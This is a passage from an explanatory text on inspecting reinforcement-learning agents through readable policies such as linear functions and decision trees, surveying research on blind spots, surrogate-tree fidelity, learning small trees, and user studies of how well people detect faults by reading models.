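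In the other game, FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes made of steel or copper, but the agent can't observe the material. It loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. With the lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help averaged -316 and one that always asked averaged 12.7. With a model learned from corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and averaged -125, much better than never asking but still far from safe. With a model learned from demonstrations followed by judgements, it asked 5% of the time and averaged -373, worse than never asking. The oracle's demonstrations started low, where the agent's own actions were still acceptable, so the model marked those states as safe and the agent continued into dangerous ones.

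The method also assumes that blind spots are related to something the agent can observe. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right, so the fruit's position is a useful clue. If bad fruit were equally common everywhere, its position would not help. A person reading the agent's function can start more simply, by checking the list of features. Someone who knows the real game would notice that the list has no entry for the kind of fruit.

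In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), the same group, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, used human demonstrations to identify features that the person relied on and the agent lacked, then let the person and the agent hand over control to each other. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), they acknowledged that the original method had not worked well in some settings. They improved it by also applying each correction to the states likely to follow and by adding a few corrections to the demonstrations. They also found that imperfect demonstrations could help because these covered more varied situations.

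### A correct summary that is an unsafe rule

The best-known fault that people found by reading a model comes from medicine. It involved supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and the models learned to predict an outcome from patient records.

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one readable model learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

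The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem but worried about similar patterns they couldn't see, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received more intensive treatment.

Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care they usually get, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what will happen without that care.

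In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, Brown and Petrik (2018) retell the case and say that decision trees recommended sending patients with asthma home. In the account by Caruana and colleagues, the rule only predicted that these patients had a lower risk. It would have become a recommendation if a hospital had sent patients home because their predicted risk was low.

An action-value function avoids part of this problem because it would estimate the value of sending a patient with asthma home. But if doctors almost never sent such patients home, the data contain hardly any examples of the outcome, and the estimate is mostly a guess based on other patients.

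Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by setting the asthma weight to zero or making it positive. With a weight of zero, the model ignores asthma, which is better than predicting a lower risk for patients with asthma but still wrong if asthma makes it more dangerous to stay at home. Removing a suspicious effect can therefore make a model ignore a feature it should use.

### Deciding whether it is a fault

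An analyst who finds that an agent ignores a feature can settle the matter in three steps:

1. Name two or more states that the agent treats alike because it ignores the feature. Include states that are rare in training but possible after deployment.
2. Work out whether the best action is the same in all of them, from the physics, a simulator or someone who knows the task.
3. If the best action differs, estimate what the agent's mistake costs and how often it will occur.

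| Agent | States it treats alike | Does the best action differ? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole on an endless track, ignores position | Upright pole, cart at 0 or at 100 | No | None |
| Mountain Car, ignores position | Moving right at the same speed, low on the right-hand hill or close to the flag | Yes | About 25 to 70 extra steps from a start at -0.5 |
| Cart Pole, ignores the cart's position and velocity | Upright pole, cart at rest in the middle or moving outwards near the end | Yes | Nothing in 200 steps, almost certain failure in continuous use |
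| Catcher, can't see the kind of fruit | Good or bad fruit overhead | Yes | 100 points for being under bad fruit |
| Pneumonia model with an asthma weight of zero, used for admissions | The same patient with or without asthma | Probably | Possibly a death |

To measure how much value a wrong action loses, the analyst needs action values from a source other than the agent, because the agent's own values don't distinguish the states in question. For their simulated oracle, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second agent on the full state and used its values to calculate the loss from each wrong action. The lenient version of the oracle flagged an action only when the loss exceeded a cutoff, which for Catcher was the 95th percentile of all possible losses. A developer can choose a cutoff in the same way, though one based on the harm itself is easier to defend than a percentile.

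Even accurate action values can lead an analyst to underestimate how much return the agent loses by ignoring a feature, because each value assumes that the agent acts well after that action. In Cart Pole, a single push that ignores the cart's position barely reduces the return if a better agent takes over at the next step and steers the cart back. But an agent that ignores position will make the same mistake at every step until the cart runs off the track. To estimate the lost return, the analyst has to compare complete runs of the agent with runs of one that uses the feature, and the runs have to be as long as the agent will operate after deployment.

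## Whether the function that was read is the agent that will run

A fault in a linear function or a tree is a fault in the agent only if the agent uses that function to choose its actions, and often it doesn't. Many published trees are surrogate models of neural networks, and the developer may deploy the network instead.

### Three ways to deploy

The simplest arrangement is to train a readable function and deploy it. If pushing left has the highest value in some state, the agent will push left there. The program around the function still has to supply the same features in the same units, break ties the same way, and use the full coefficients instead of the rounded ones in a printout. It also has to stop learning, because any further update changes the function.

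A developer can also train a network, fit a tree to it and deploy the tree. Any fault in the tree is then a fault in the agent, even if the network would have acted correctly. But the network's test results don't carry over to the tree, so the developer has to test the tree too.

In the hardest case, people read the tree while the network runs. Anything they find is only a reason to check the network.

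| What people read | What runs | If they find a fault | If they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own function | The same function | The agent has it | The agent may still have faults they missed |
| A surrogate model | The surrogate | The agent has it | The same, and the network's test results don't count |
| A surrogate model | The network | The network may or may not have it | The network may have faults that the surrogate lacks |

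In the last row, the answer depends on fidelity, which researchers measure either as the average difference between the two models' action values or as the share of states in which both choose the same action. Both measures are averages, so they can hide a local failure. If a Cart Pole network spends 1% of its steps near the end of the track, a tree can agree with it on 99% of steps and still disagree on every step there. A more useful check is to run the network on states from the suspicious leaf and count how often the tree agrees with it.

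### Linear model U-trees

In 2018, *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* introduced what its four researchers believed was the first method for imitating a network's action-value function with a readable model. It grows one tree per action, and each leaf holds a small linear function of the features:

1. The trained network plays the task, at first with many random actions and later with fewer. At each step, the program records the state, the action and the network's action value for that pair.
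2. The program sends each record to a leaf in that action's tree.
3. It adjusts the leaf's coefficients to bring the predictions closer to the network's values.
4. If this no longer helps enough, it splits the leaf at the threshold that most reduces the variance of the network's values. The new leaves start with the old leaf's coefficients.

The researchers also trained trees on states recorded throughout the network's own training, labelled with the finished network's values.

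To summarise a tree, they scored how much each feature influences it. The influence of one split is

(1 + feature's squared coefficient / sum of all squared coefficients) × reduction in variance

where the coefficients come from the linear function at the node that the program split. A feature's total influence is the sum over all splits on it. In Mountain Car, velocity scored 376.86 and position 171.28. In Cart Pole, the pole's angle scored 30,542, the cart's velocity 8,088, the cart's position 7,172 and the pole's angular velocity 2,954. The paper notes that the top feature in each task matches the common understanding of the task.

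These scores need careful reading, partly because the first factor, which lies between 1 and 2, depends on the units. Mountain Car's units favour velocity. With the made-up linear agent's coefficients (200 for velocity and 10 for position), the factor is almost 2 for velocity and almost 1 for position. If the real factors were similar, the reductions in variance alone would be about 189 for velocity and 171 for position, and velocity's large lead would nearly disappear. The formula also gives equal weight to a split that affects a handful of states and one that affects thousands, if both reduce the variance equally.

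A bigger problem is that influence, like any score based on variance, does not measure whether a split changes the agent's choices. Angular velocity had the least influence in Cart Pole, yet it is one of the two features in Vos and Verwer's four-leaf tree. A developer who dropped it for its low influence would remove a feature that a good Cart Pole agent needs.

### Low error and poor play

The researchers compared their trees with trees built by two standard regression methods, CART and M5. They used each model to play 100 games of Mountain Car by taking the action with the highest predicted value.

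| Model | Average error in action values | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | – | -126.43 |
| CART, constant leaves | 0.284 | 1,772 | -157.19 |
| M5, constant leaves | 0.265 | 780 | -200.00 |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.183 | 240 | -178.72 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | 621 | -154.57 |
| Linear model U-tree, from the finished network's play | 0.475 | 453 | -149.91 |

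The M5 tree with linear leaves had the lowest error but played much worse than the U-tree, whose error was more than twice as large. The M5 tree with constant leaves never reached the flag.

An error of 0.183 can change which action a tree ranks highest in Mountain Car, because the action gaps are small. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that is 120 steps from the flag loses only 0.30 in return if a wrong push delays it by one step. If a tree's prediction is 0.183 too low for the right action and 0.183 too high for the wrong one, the tree ranks the wrong action higher. Each such mistake reduces the return only slightly, but a tree that makes it at every step in some region may never get the car up the hill.

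The paper attributes the problem to the training data. Early in its training the network often chose bad actions, and CART and M5 fit those states as closely as the rest. The U-tree's updates favour recent records, which come from better play. In Cart Pole, the regression trees tended to fail when the pole was leaning and moving fast, which is when the choice of action matters most. Of the fitted models, the U-tree did best in Cart Pole on both measures, with an average score of 145.80 against the network's 175.52.

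These trees are also too large to read in full. The Mountain Car tree with 453 leaves has about 1,360 coefficients and constants. A Cart Pole tree with 416 leaves has about 2,080, compared with 4,610 adjustable numbers in the small Cart Pole network described at the start. A person can still follow the path for one state and read the linear function at its end.

### Pruned trees and sturdier networks

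Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, later tested whether pruning helps. After training, they gathered new data and compared the linear function at each split with the leaves below it. They removed the leaves if the function predicted the network's values better than the leaves did together.

They also trained two networks per task to about the same score and measured how much random noise they could add to each network's action values before it played worse. They called the network that tolerated more noise the more robust one. These are the results for two of their three tasks:

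| Imitated network | Pruned afterwards | Leaves | Median error | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, less robust | No | 121 | 3.30 | 19.4 | 500 |
| Cart Pole, less robust | Yes | 64 | 1.20 | 17.3 | 500 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | No | 117 | 1.60 | 53.9 | 500 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | Yes | 85 | 1.42 | 62.2 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, less robust | No | 196 | 140.2 | -200.0 | -146.5 |
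| Mountain Car, less robust | Yes | 153 | 130.9 | -200.0 | -146.5 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | No | 195 | 497.2 | -155.1 | -141.3 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | Yes | 160 | 479.5 | -155.5 | -141.3 |

Pruning made the trees smaller and usually more accurate, but had mixed effects on play. The pruned tree in the second row had the lowest error of the four Cart Pole trees but scored only 17.3, less than the 21.4 from random pushing. That tree can't balance a pole, so reading it is a poor way to learn how the network balances one for 500 steps.

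In Mountain Car, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Green and Sheppard used, every possible return lies between -100 and 0. A median error of 497 therefore means that the network, the tree or both predicted impossible values, which a bounds check would have caught. Even so, the trees with these large errors reached the flag, while those with errors around 140 did not.

Green and Sheppard suggest that a tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network rarely visited, where the network's values are poor, and that a robust network gives the tree better guidance there. This is plausible, but with only two networks per task, some other difference between them could explain the results. The error column also gives the error of five trees' averaged prediction, while the scores come from each tree playing separately, so single trees probably had larger errors than the table lists.

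They also had to change the original algorithm to set each new leaf's coefficients to small random numbers, because new leaves that inherited their parent's coefficients performed very poorly.

### Learning a small tree without a network

One way to avoid the fidelity problem is to learn a small tree from rewards and deploy it. The U-tree paper tried this with an older tree algorithm, which never reached the flag in Mountain Car and scored 20.93 in Cart Pole.

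Decision trees are hard to optimize in reinforcement learning. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments that each slightly improve the result, but moving a threshold in a tree usually changes nothing until it passes a recorded state, when that state's action changes abruptly. The number of possible trees also grows so quickly with depth that trying them all is feasible only for tiny ones. The value of a split also depends on the rest of the tree, because the actions in one leaf determine which states the agent meets later.

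Topin, Milani and colleagues, in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, turned tree-building into a reinforcement-learning task of its own. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task by its states, actions, rewards and transitions.) The agent doesn't see the features. It sees only a lower and an upper bound for each one, and it can pay a small penalty to test a feature against a threshold. In Mountain Car, one step might go like this:

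1. The bounds start at the full ranges, -1.2 to 0.6 for position and -0.07 to 0.07 for velocity.
2. The agent tests whether velocity is at most 0. It is 0.02, so the velocity bounds become 0 to 0.07.
3. The agent accelerates right. The car moves, and the bounds return to the full ranges.

To extract the tree, a program gives the policy the full ranges and checks which action it chooses. If the action is a test, the program adds a split to the tree and repeats the procedure for both outcomes. If it is an ordinary action, the program adds a leaf. In this example, the result might be "accelerate left if velocity is at most 0, otherwise right", which means pushing in the direction of motion.

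A neural network can do the learning, because a network that receives only the bounds behaves exactly like the tree extracted from it. The developer therefore does not need to measure how closely the tree matches the network, and can deploy the tree and discard the network. A second network sees the full state during training and supplies better training targets, but it never chooses an action.

On Cart Pole with a 200-step limit and at most two tests per path, three versions of the new method averaged 198.72, 199.32 and 200.00 over 50 trials. VIPER, a standard method for imitating a network with a tree, scored 200.00. On an artificial road with potholes, one version of the new method did better than VIPER, averaging 49.18 compared with about 46.3.

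### Untested features as hidden state

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, could not reproduce the Cart Pole scores. Over 20 training runs per setting, the best version based on a deep Q-network averaged 53 out of 200, and the best based on PPO averaged 139. A few runs found good trees, with scores up to 175, but the most common results were useless trees that always pushed in one direction or kept testing a feature without acting. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the two groups limited a tree's depth. Topin and colleagues describe forbidding further tests after a set number in a row, while Kohler and colleagues ended the episode or subtracted reward when the agent made too many tests, or set no limit. Trees that imitated a network, with at most two tests per path, were consistently better, and a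 typical one scored 185.

They explain that the features a tree hasn't tested act as hidden state. Suppose a Mountain Car agent has tested only velocity and found it positive. The car could be at the bottom of the valley or just below the flag, and the agent has to treat both alike. The value it learns for accelerating right is an average over those positions, weighted by how often the car is in each. If the agent then changes its action for negative velocities, the car visits different positions, and the average changes even though this leaf has not. Q-learning therefore corrects its estimates towards targets that move whenever it changes another part of the tree. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

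To check this, Kohler and colleagues used a grid of four squares in which the agent earns a reward for every action it takes in the bottom-right square. A tree needs only one split to represent a perfect policy, which moves right in the left-hand column and down in the right-hand one. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times, with 100 different rewards for making a test and 100 random seeds for each. The most common result was a tree with no splits, which always moves in the same direction. By their formulas, with a reward of 0.5 per test, such a tree has a value of about 50 and the best tree about 74.

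In a second experiment, they fixed that reward at 0.5 and tried many combinations of settings, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs, and the best policy in 50% of runs when it had access to the full state. Giving the training targets access to the full state, as Topin and colleagues had done, helped but did not make learning reliable.

They then removed the effect of hidden state with a task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. Because the agent's choices don't affect which states it meets, the averages don't change, and the algorithms consistently found the best tree. That task is also easier because the agent doesn't have to plan ahead. But the four-square grid does require planning, and the success rate there was also far higher with the full state visible, so the explanation looks sound.

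A feature missing from a tree may be a sign of failed training. If a directly trained tree always takes the same action, the algorithm may have stopped at a trivial solution, and the features the tree never tests may matter a great deal.

Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation, or trees whose shape is fixed in advance, for future work. But they give an example in which imitation fails even with a perfect teacher. In the four-square grid, every action is equally good once the agent has reached the goal. If the teacher breaks ties by taking the first action in the list, it usually moves left there. Its policy then uses three actions (right, down and left), but a tree with one split can represent only two. The imitating tree may copy the pointless move left and get an important move wrong. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree.

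### Computing the best small tree

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calculates a decision-tree policy instead of learning one, using a finite list of states and the exact probability and reward of every transition. It starts from a random policy, calculates the value of each state under it, and searches for the tree whose actions look best given those values. It then repeats the process with the new tree. To speed up the search, it divides the possible trees into groups, calculates an upper limit on the value of any tree in a group, and discards the group if that limit is below the value of the best tree found so far.

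The experiments compared the new method with an earlier exact method by Vos and Verwer on nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 states, using trees with up to eight leaves and allowing an hour for each task. According to the paper, the new method "consistently outperforms" the old one when it starts from a tree the old one found in five minutes, but the paper's table shows it ahead on five tasks, level on one and behind on three. On a network-protocol task called firewire, it raised the normalised return from 0.05 to 0.64. On a task where a tiger chases an antelope, it scored 0.65 against the old method's 0.81, although it scored 0.84 without the starting tree.

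The method is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if some tree of the permitted size is optimal for the whole task, and often no tree with eight leaves is. In the experiments, each round also adjusted only about half of the tree's parameters and stopped after five minutes. The method can't handle Mountain Car or Cart Pole directly because their features are continuous. Dividing Mountain Car into a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities would give 10,000 states, slightly more than the largest task tested. Cart Pole would have 160,000 states with only 20 values per feature.

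When the tree is the agent, a reader can see from its splits how the agent will behave once deployed. The tiger's tree, for example, covers 625 states with eight rules. Xiong and colleagues describe one pair of rules as moving the tiger up when it is below the antelope and down when it is above. That description is wrong, because the split compares the tiger's height with 0.4, not with the antelope's height. If the antelope is in the bottom row and the tiger is one row higher, the rule moves the tiger up, away from the antelope.

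### Pruning by test score

A developer can also start with a large tree and cut it down. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to the actions of trained networks. The leaves hold only actions. The Mountain Car tree had at most 340 leaves and scored -102, against -101 for its network, and the Cart Pole tree scored 488 against 500. The trees lost more on harder tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. In Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and its network only 149, so the tree clearly wasn't a close copy of the network.

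The main pruning method runs the tree, counts how often the agent visits each node, and removes the least visited ones in batches. After each batch, it runs the tree again and keeps the change if the average reward has fallen by no more than a set amount and is still above a fixed floor. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half. It also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which never changes the agent's behaviour. In one example, it reduced a Cart Pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance.

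Ringer and Tokic record every accepted edit, so a reviewer can see how each cut changed the score. But the scores are noisy, so the process may have accepted some harmful cuts and rejected some harmless ones. For example, a tree for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls scored 138 with 116 leaves (standard deviation 164) and 206 with 32 leaves (standard deviation 91).

The method also targets the branches that an inspector most needs to see. Rarely visited branches may handle rare but dangerous situations, and ordinary test episodes may contain too few of these for the average reward to drop when a branch is removed. The pruned tree then has no rule for those situations. This describes the agent accurately if the developer deploys the pruned tree, but if the network runs instead, it may still have the rule, because the method accepts edits based on reward and never checks whether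 the tree agrees with the network.

### Agreement and score in Atari games

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fits readable models to networks that play two Atari games from the screen image. A neural network first compresses the image into 16 numbers. For each recorded state, the method calculates how much each number contributed to the agent's choice (its Shapley value). It then sorts the states by these contributions into one group per action and picks a state on the boundary between each pair of groups. The older SILVER method inferred the actions at the boundaries from distances between groups, which works only with two actions. The new version runs the original agent on each boundary state to get its action, then fits a tree or a regression to the results.

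Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of actions, so 1,000 recorded episodes are reduced to 36 labelled states, and it isn't surprising that fidelity varied. One logistic regression chose the same action as its network in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but played badly. A tree for the other game, Road Runner, agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network. A developer could reasonably deploy that tree, but someone who read it to predict the network's next action would be wrong almost half the time.

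The trees are also hard to check against the game. One of them begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 measures. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this and hope to use vision-language models to work out what the features mean. Until then, a reader can't tell whether the agent ignores the ghosts, because no feature is labelled as a ghost.

Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. In four trials, participants received Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. The study recorded their accuracy and response times, and afterwards they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach improves people's understanding of the agent. But the correct answer in each trial was the tree's action, even in states where the network would act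 differently. The accuracy scores therefore measure how well people can follow the tree, which they can do by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the numbers mean or what the network would do.

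## How well people find faults by reading

A person can work through a linear function or a tree correctly and still not notice that it makes no sense. Most user studies measure how easily people follow a model or how much they like it. There is less evidence on whether people detect faults, and it consists of a few documented cases in which someone found one and some experiments in which the researchers already knew what was wrong.

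### Two faults that readers found

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that turn the screen into a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. They trained a small neural network on these features and fitted a decision tree to it. When they followed the tree's path for one moment of a game, they saw that it tested the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

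This surprised the researchers, who looked more closely at the game and found that the computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore track the paddle instead of the ball as long as the opponent keeps playing that way. To check whether the agents were relying on the paddle, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play.

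Ordinary neural networks trained on the screen image failed the same test, so the fault wasn't limited to the tree. Importance maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice. They had marked the ball and both paddles, which had looked sensible. An agent trained without the opponent in its list of objects could play both versions of the game.

The other find comes from DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a decision tree directly, so the tree they read was the agent itself. It solved the task consistently, but its splits showed that it ignored the goal. It had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.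 When the researchers placed the goal and lava randomly, the agent got stuck, as did neural networks trained on the original task. A tree trained with random placements solved the new version.

There was good reason to suspect a fault in DistShift beforehand, because its designers made it to test for this kind of failure and kept the goal in the same corner during training. An engineer who knew that could have moved the goal and watched the agent fail without reading anything. (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the case again as an example.) Reading helped more in Pong, because nobody had a reason to hide the opponent until they saw the tree.

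In both cases, the readers knew what the agent's choices should have depended on, and the features had understandable names. The cases show that people can find faults this way, but not how often they do, because faults that nobody notices don't become case studies.

### Following a policy

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for Cart Pole: a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network. The researchers heavily simplified the network to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants worked out which action each policy would take in five states, then rated how understandable and usable the policy was.

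Participants rated the tree and the rule list higher than the network and spent less time on them, and all these differences were statistically significant. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

Silva and colleagues measured ratings and time but did not test whether participants could find faults. The tree and the rule list came from their own experiments, where the tree averaged 499.5 out of 500 and the rule list only 414.4, so they could have asked participants which was more likely to drop the pole, and why. The SILVER study of Ms. Pac-Man tested only how well people could follow a tree. Participants in the Racetrack study did look for weak regions, but in drawings of neural networks' action values.

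### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to do without them. They used the time a computer needs to calculate one action as a substitute for the effort of following the policy in one state, and the program's size in bytes as a substitute for the effort of reading the whole program.

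To make the comparison fair, every policy was first rewritten as a Python program that runs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same readability score whatever their size, because the computer's optimizations hid the differences between them.

They trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear functions, ordinary trees, trees whose splits combine several features, and small neural networks. The ranking depended on the measure:

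- By calculation time, trees were easier to read than neural networks, because a program follows only one path through a tree.
- By program size, a neural network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters.
- The size of a linear policy depends only on the number of features and actions. It is tiny for Mountain Car and long for a game with 180 features.

The results didn't support a fixed trade-off between readability and reward. In Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best combination of the two. In Pong, a tree gave the best combination, and the least readable policies failed to solve the game. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features, none of the imitations reached the target score. No type of policy was best in every game, so a developer has to try several on their own task.

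Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than linear functions or neural networks. But neither measure reflects whether a program has faults. A Mountain Car program consisting of the single instruction "accelerate right" never reaches the flag, yet it would get an almost perfect score on both.

### When visible coefficients made people worse

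*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on this question, with 3,800 participants. People recruited online estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was displayed.

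The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model was reasonably accurate for ordinary apartments, but it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. So the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. It would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. The researchers then measured how far each participant's own estimate fell below the model's prediction.

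In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients corrected the model less than people who didn't. The table gives the results for unusual apartments in all four experiments. The effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics, in standard deviations of the participants' answers.

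| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction, by about 0.2 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction, by about 0.35 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw any model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Less correction, by about 0.35 |
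| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No clear difference |

These effects are modest, but the harmful one appeared three times. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people shown the coefficients had so much to look at that they overlooked how strange the apartment was. The fourth experiment supports this, because a sentence directing attention to the rooms largely removed the difference. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a gap of about 0.17 remained, which may be chance. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment on its own before they saw any coefficients.

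Someone who inspects an agent differs from these participants in several ways. The participants were ordinary people who earned between $1 and $2.50, while an analyst has training and more time. They were asked to use the model to help price an apartment, not to judge it. The experiments also used only one linear model in one domain, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that trees, experts or other tasks might give different results.

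The researchers also used the coefficients to find the fault, an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments to exploit it. They add that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. The formula therefore helped people who were looking for faults, even though it distracted people who were doing something else.

The result applies most directly to an analyst who can see the coefficients while comparing action values on chosen states. The invented linear function for Cart Pole predicts a value of 98 for a pole that leans 0.2 radians and is falling at 1 radian per second. An analyst who checks the arithmetic (80 + 40 × 0.2 + 10 × 1 = 98) may feel reassured and forget that the pole's fall is about to end the episode. Deciding from the state what will happen to the pole before looking at the formula is safer.

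### Data scientists and planted problems

A smaller study comes closer to an analyst's job. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in a dataset and gave 11 data scientists models that used it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The other five had a less readable model and SHAP, a popular tool that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

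| Problem | Question to the participants | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 | Would the model work well today? | 10 of 11 |
| The model got some people wrong | How could its accuracy improve, given 20 of its mistakes? | 8 of 11 |
| Age was set to 38 for a tenth of high earners | How is age related to income? | 4 of 11 |
| Two features held the same information about education | How is each related to income? | 3 of 11 |
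| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | How are hours related to income? | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer had three different names | How is type of work related to income? | 1 of 11 |

The two problems that most participants found came with questions that nearly revealed them. For the other four, the questions only directed participants to the right feature, and they found the problem in 11 of 44 cases. The false ages produced a spike in the predictions at exactly age 38, and seven of the 11 participants didn't identify the cause.

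This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on one person reading a function once. It doesn't directly estimate how well people find faults in action-value functions, because there were few participants and the problems were in the data rather than in an agent's behaviour. A Mountain Car agent also has only two features and exactly known physics, whereas there are no known equations for income.

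Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in their research could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though this was less true of people with more experience. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users trusted such tools too much.

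Researchers could measure detection directly by planting known faults in linear or decision-tree agents and counting the faults that readers find. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested whether 13 participants could find planted faults in simulated driving agents, one of which tried to hit other cars. But the participants searched for clips of the agents' behaviour and didn't read the agents themselves.

### Inventing a reason for a rule

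Faults are harder to see because readers readily explain them away. A reader who finds a strange split usually thinks of a reason for it within seconds, and that reason may be wrong. For example, Xiong and colleagues described their tiger as moving towards the antelope, but the split compared the tiger's height with a fixed number.

Silva and colleagues trained an agent to fly drones over wildfires. The drones start in random places on a map, and two fires spread slowly from the southeast to the northwest. The agent's tree never uses the actions "south" and "east", which Silva and colleagues explain by the direction of the fires' spread. That justifies moving north and west more often, but a drone that starts northwest of both fires can't get closer by moving in either direction. It can only wait for the fires to arrive. Leaving out the two actions may lower the score very little, since the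 tree scored much better than a neural network on this task. Testing drones that start in the northwest corner would show how large the effect is.

Even the Pong study contains an untested explanation. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle more than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes its position less reliable. But their program read the objects' positions from the game's memory, not the screen, so the flicker may have played no part. Their main finding doesn't depend on this explanation, because they tested that finding separately by hiding the opponent.

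An explanation is useful if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, if the drones ignore the south because the fires never require them to go there, they should lose nothing by ignoring it, wherever they start. "The agent has found a clever strategy" leads to no prediction, because it would fit any rule in any tree.

### Writing down expectations first

After reading an action-value function, reviewers can too easily believe they would have expected whatever it does. The best defence is for them to write down, before reading the function, what a sensible agent would do.

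Some evidence for this comes from the after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed for discussing training exercises. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted it for people who assess AI agents. A facilitator first explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen. The assessor then identifies what did happen, describes why, and notes what can be learned from it. At the end, the assessor draws conclusions from all the decisions.

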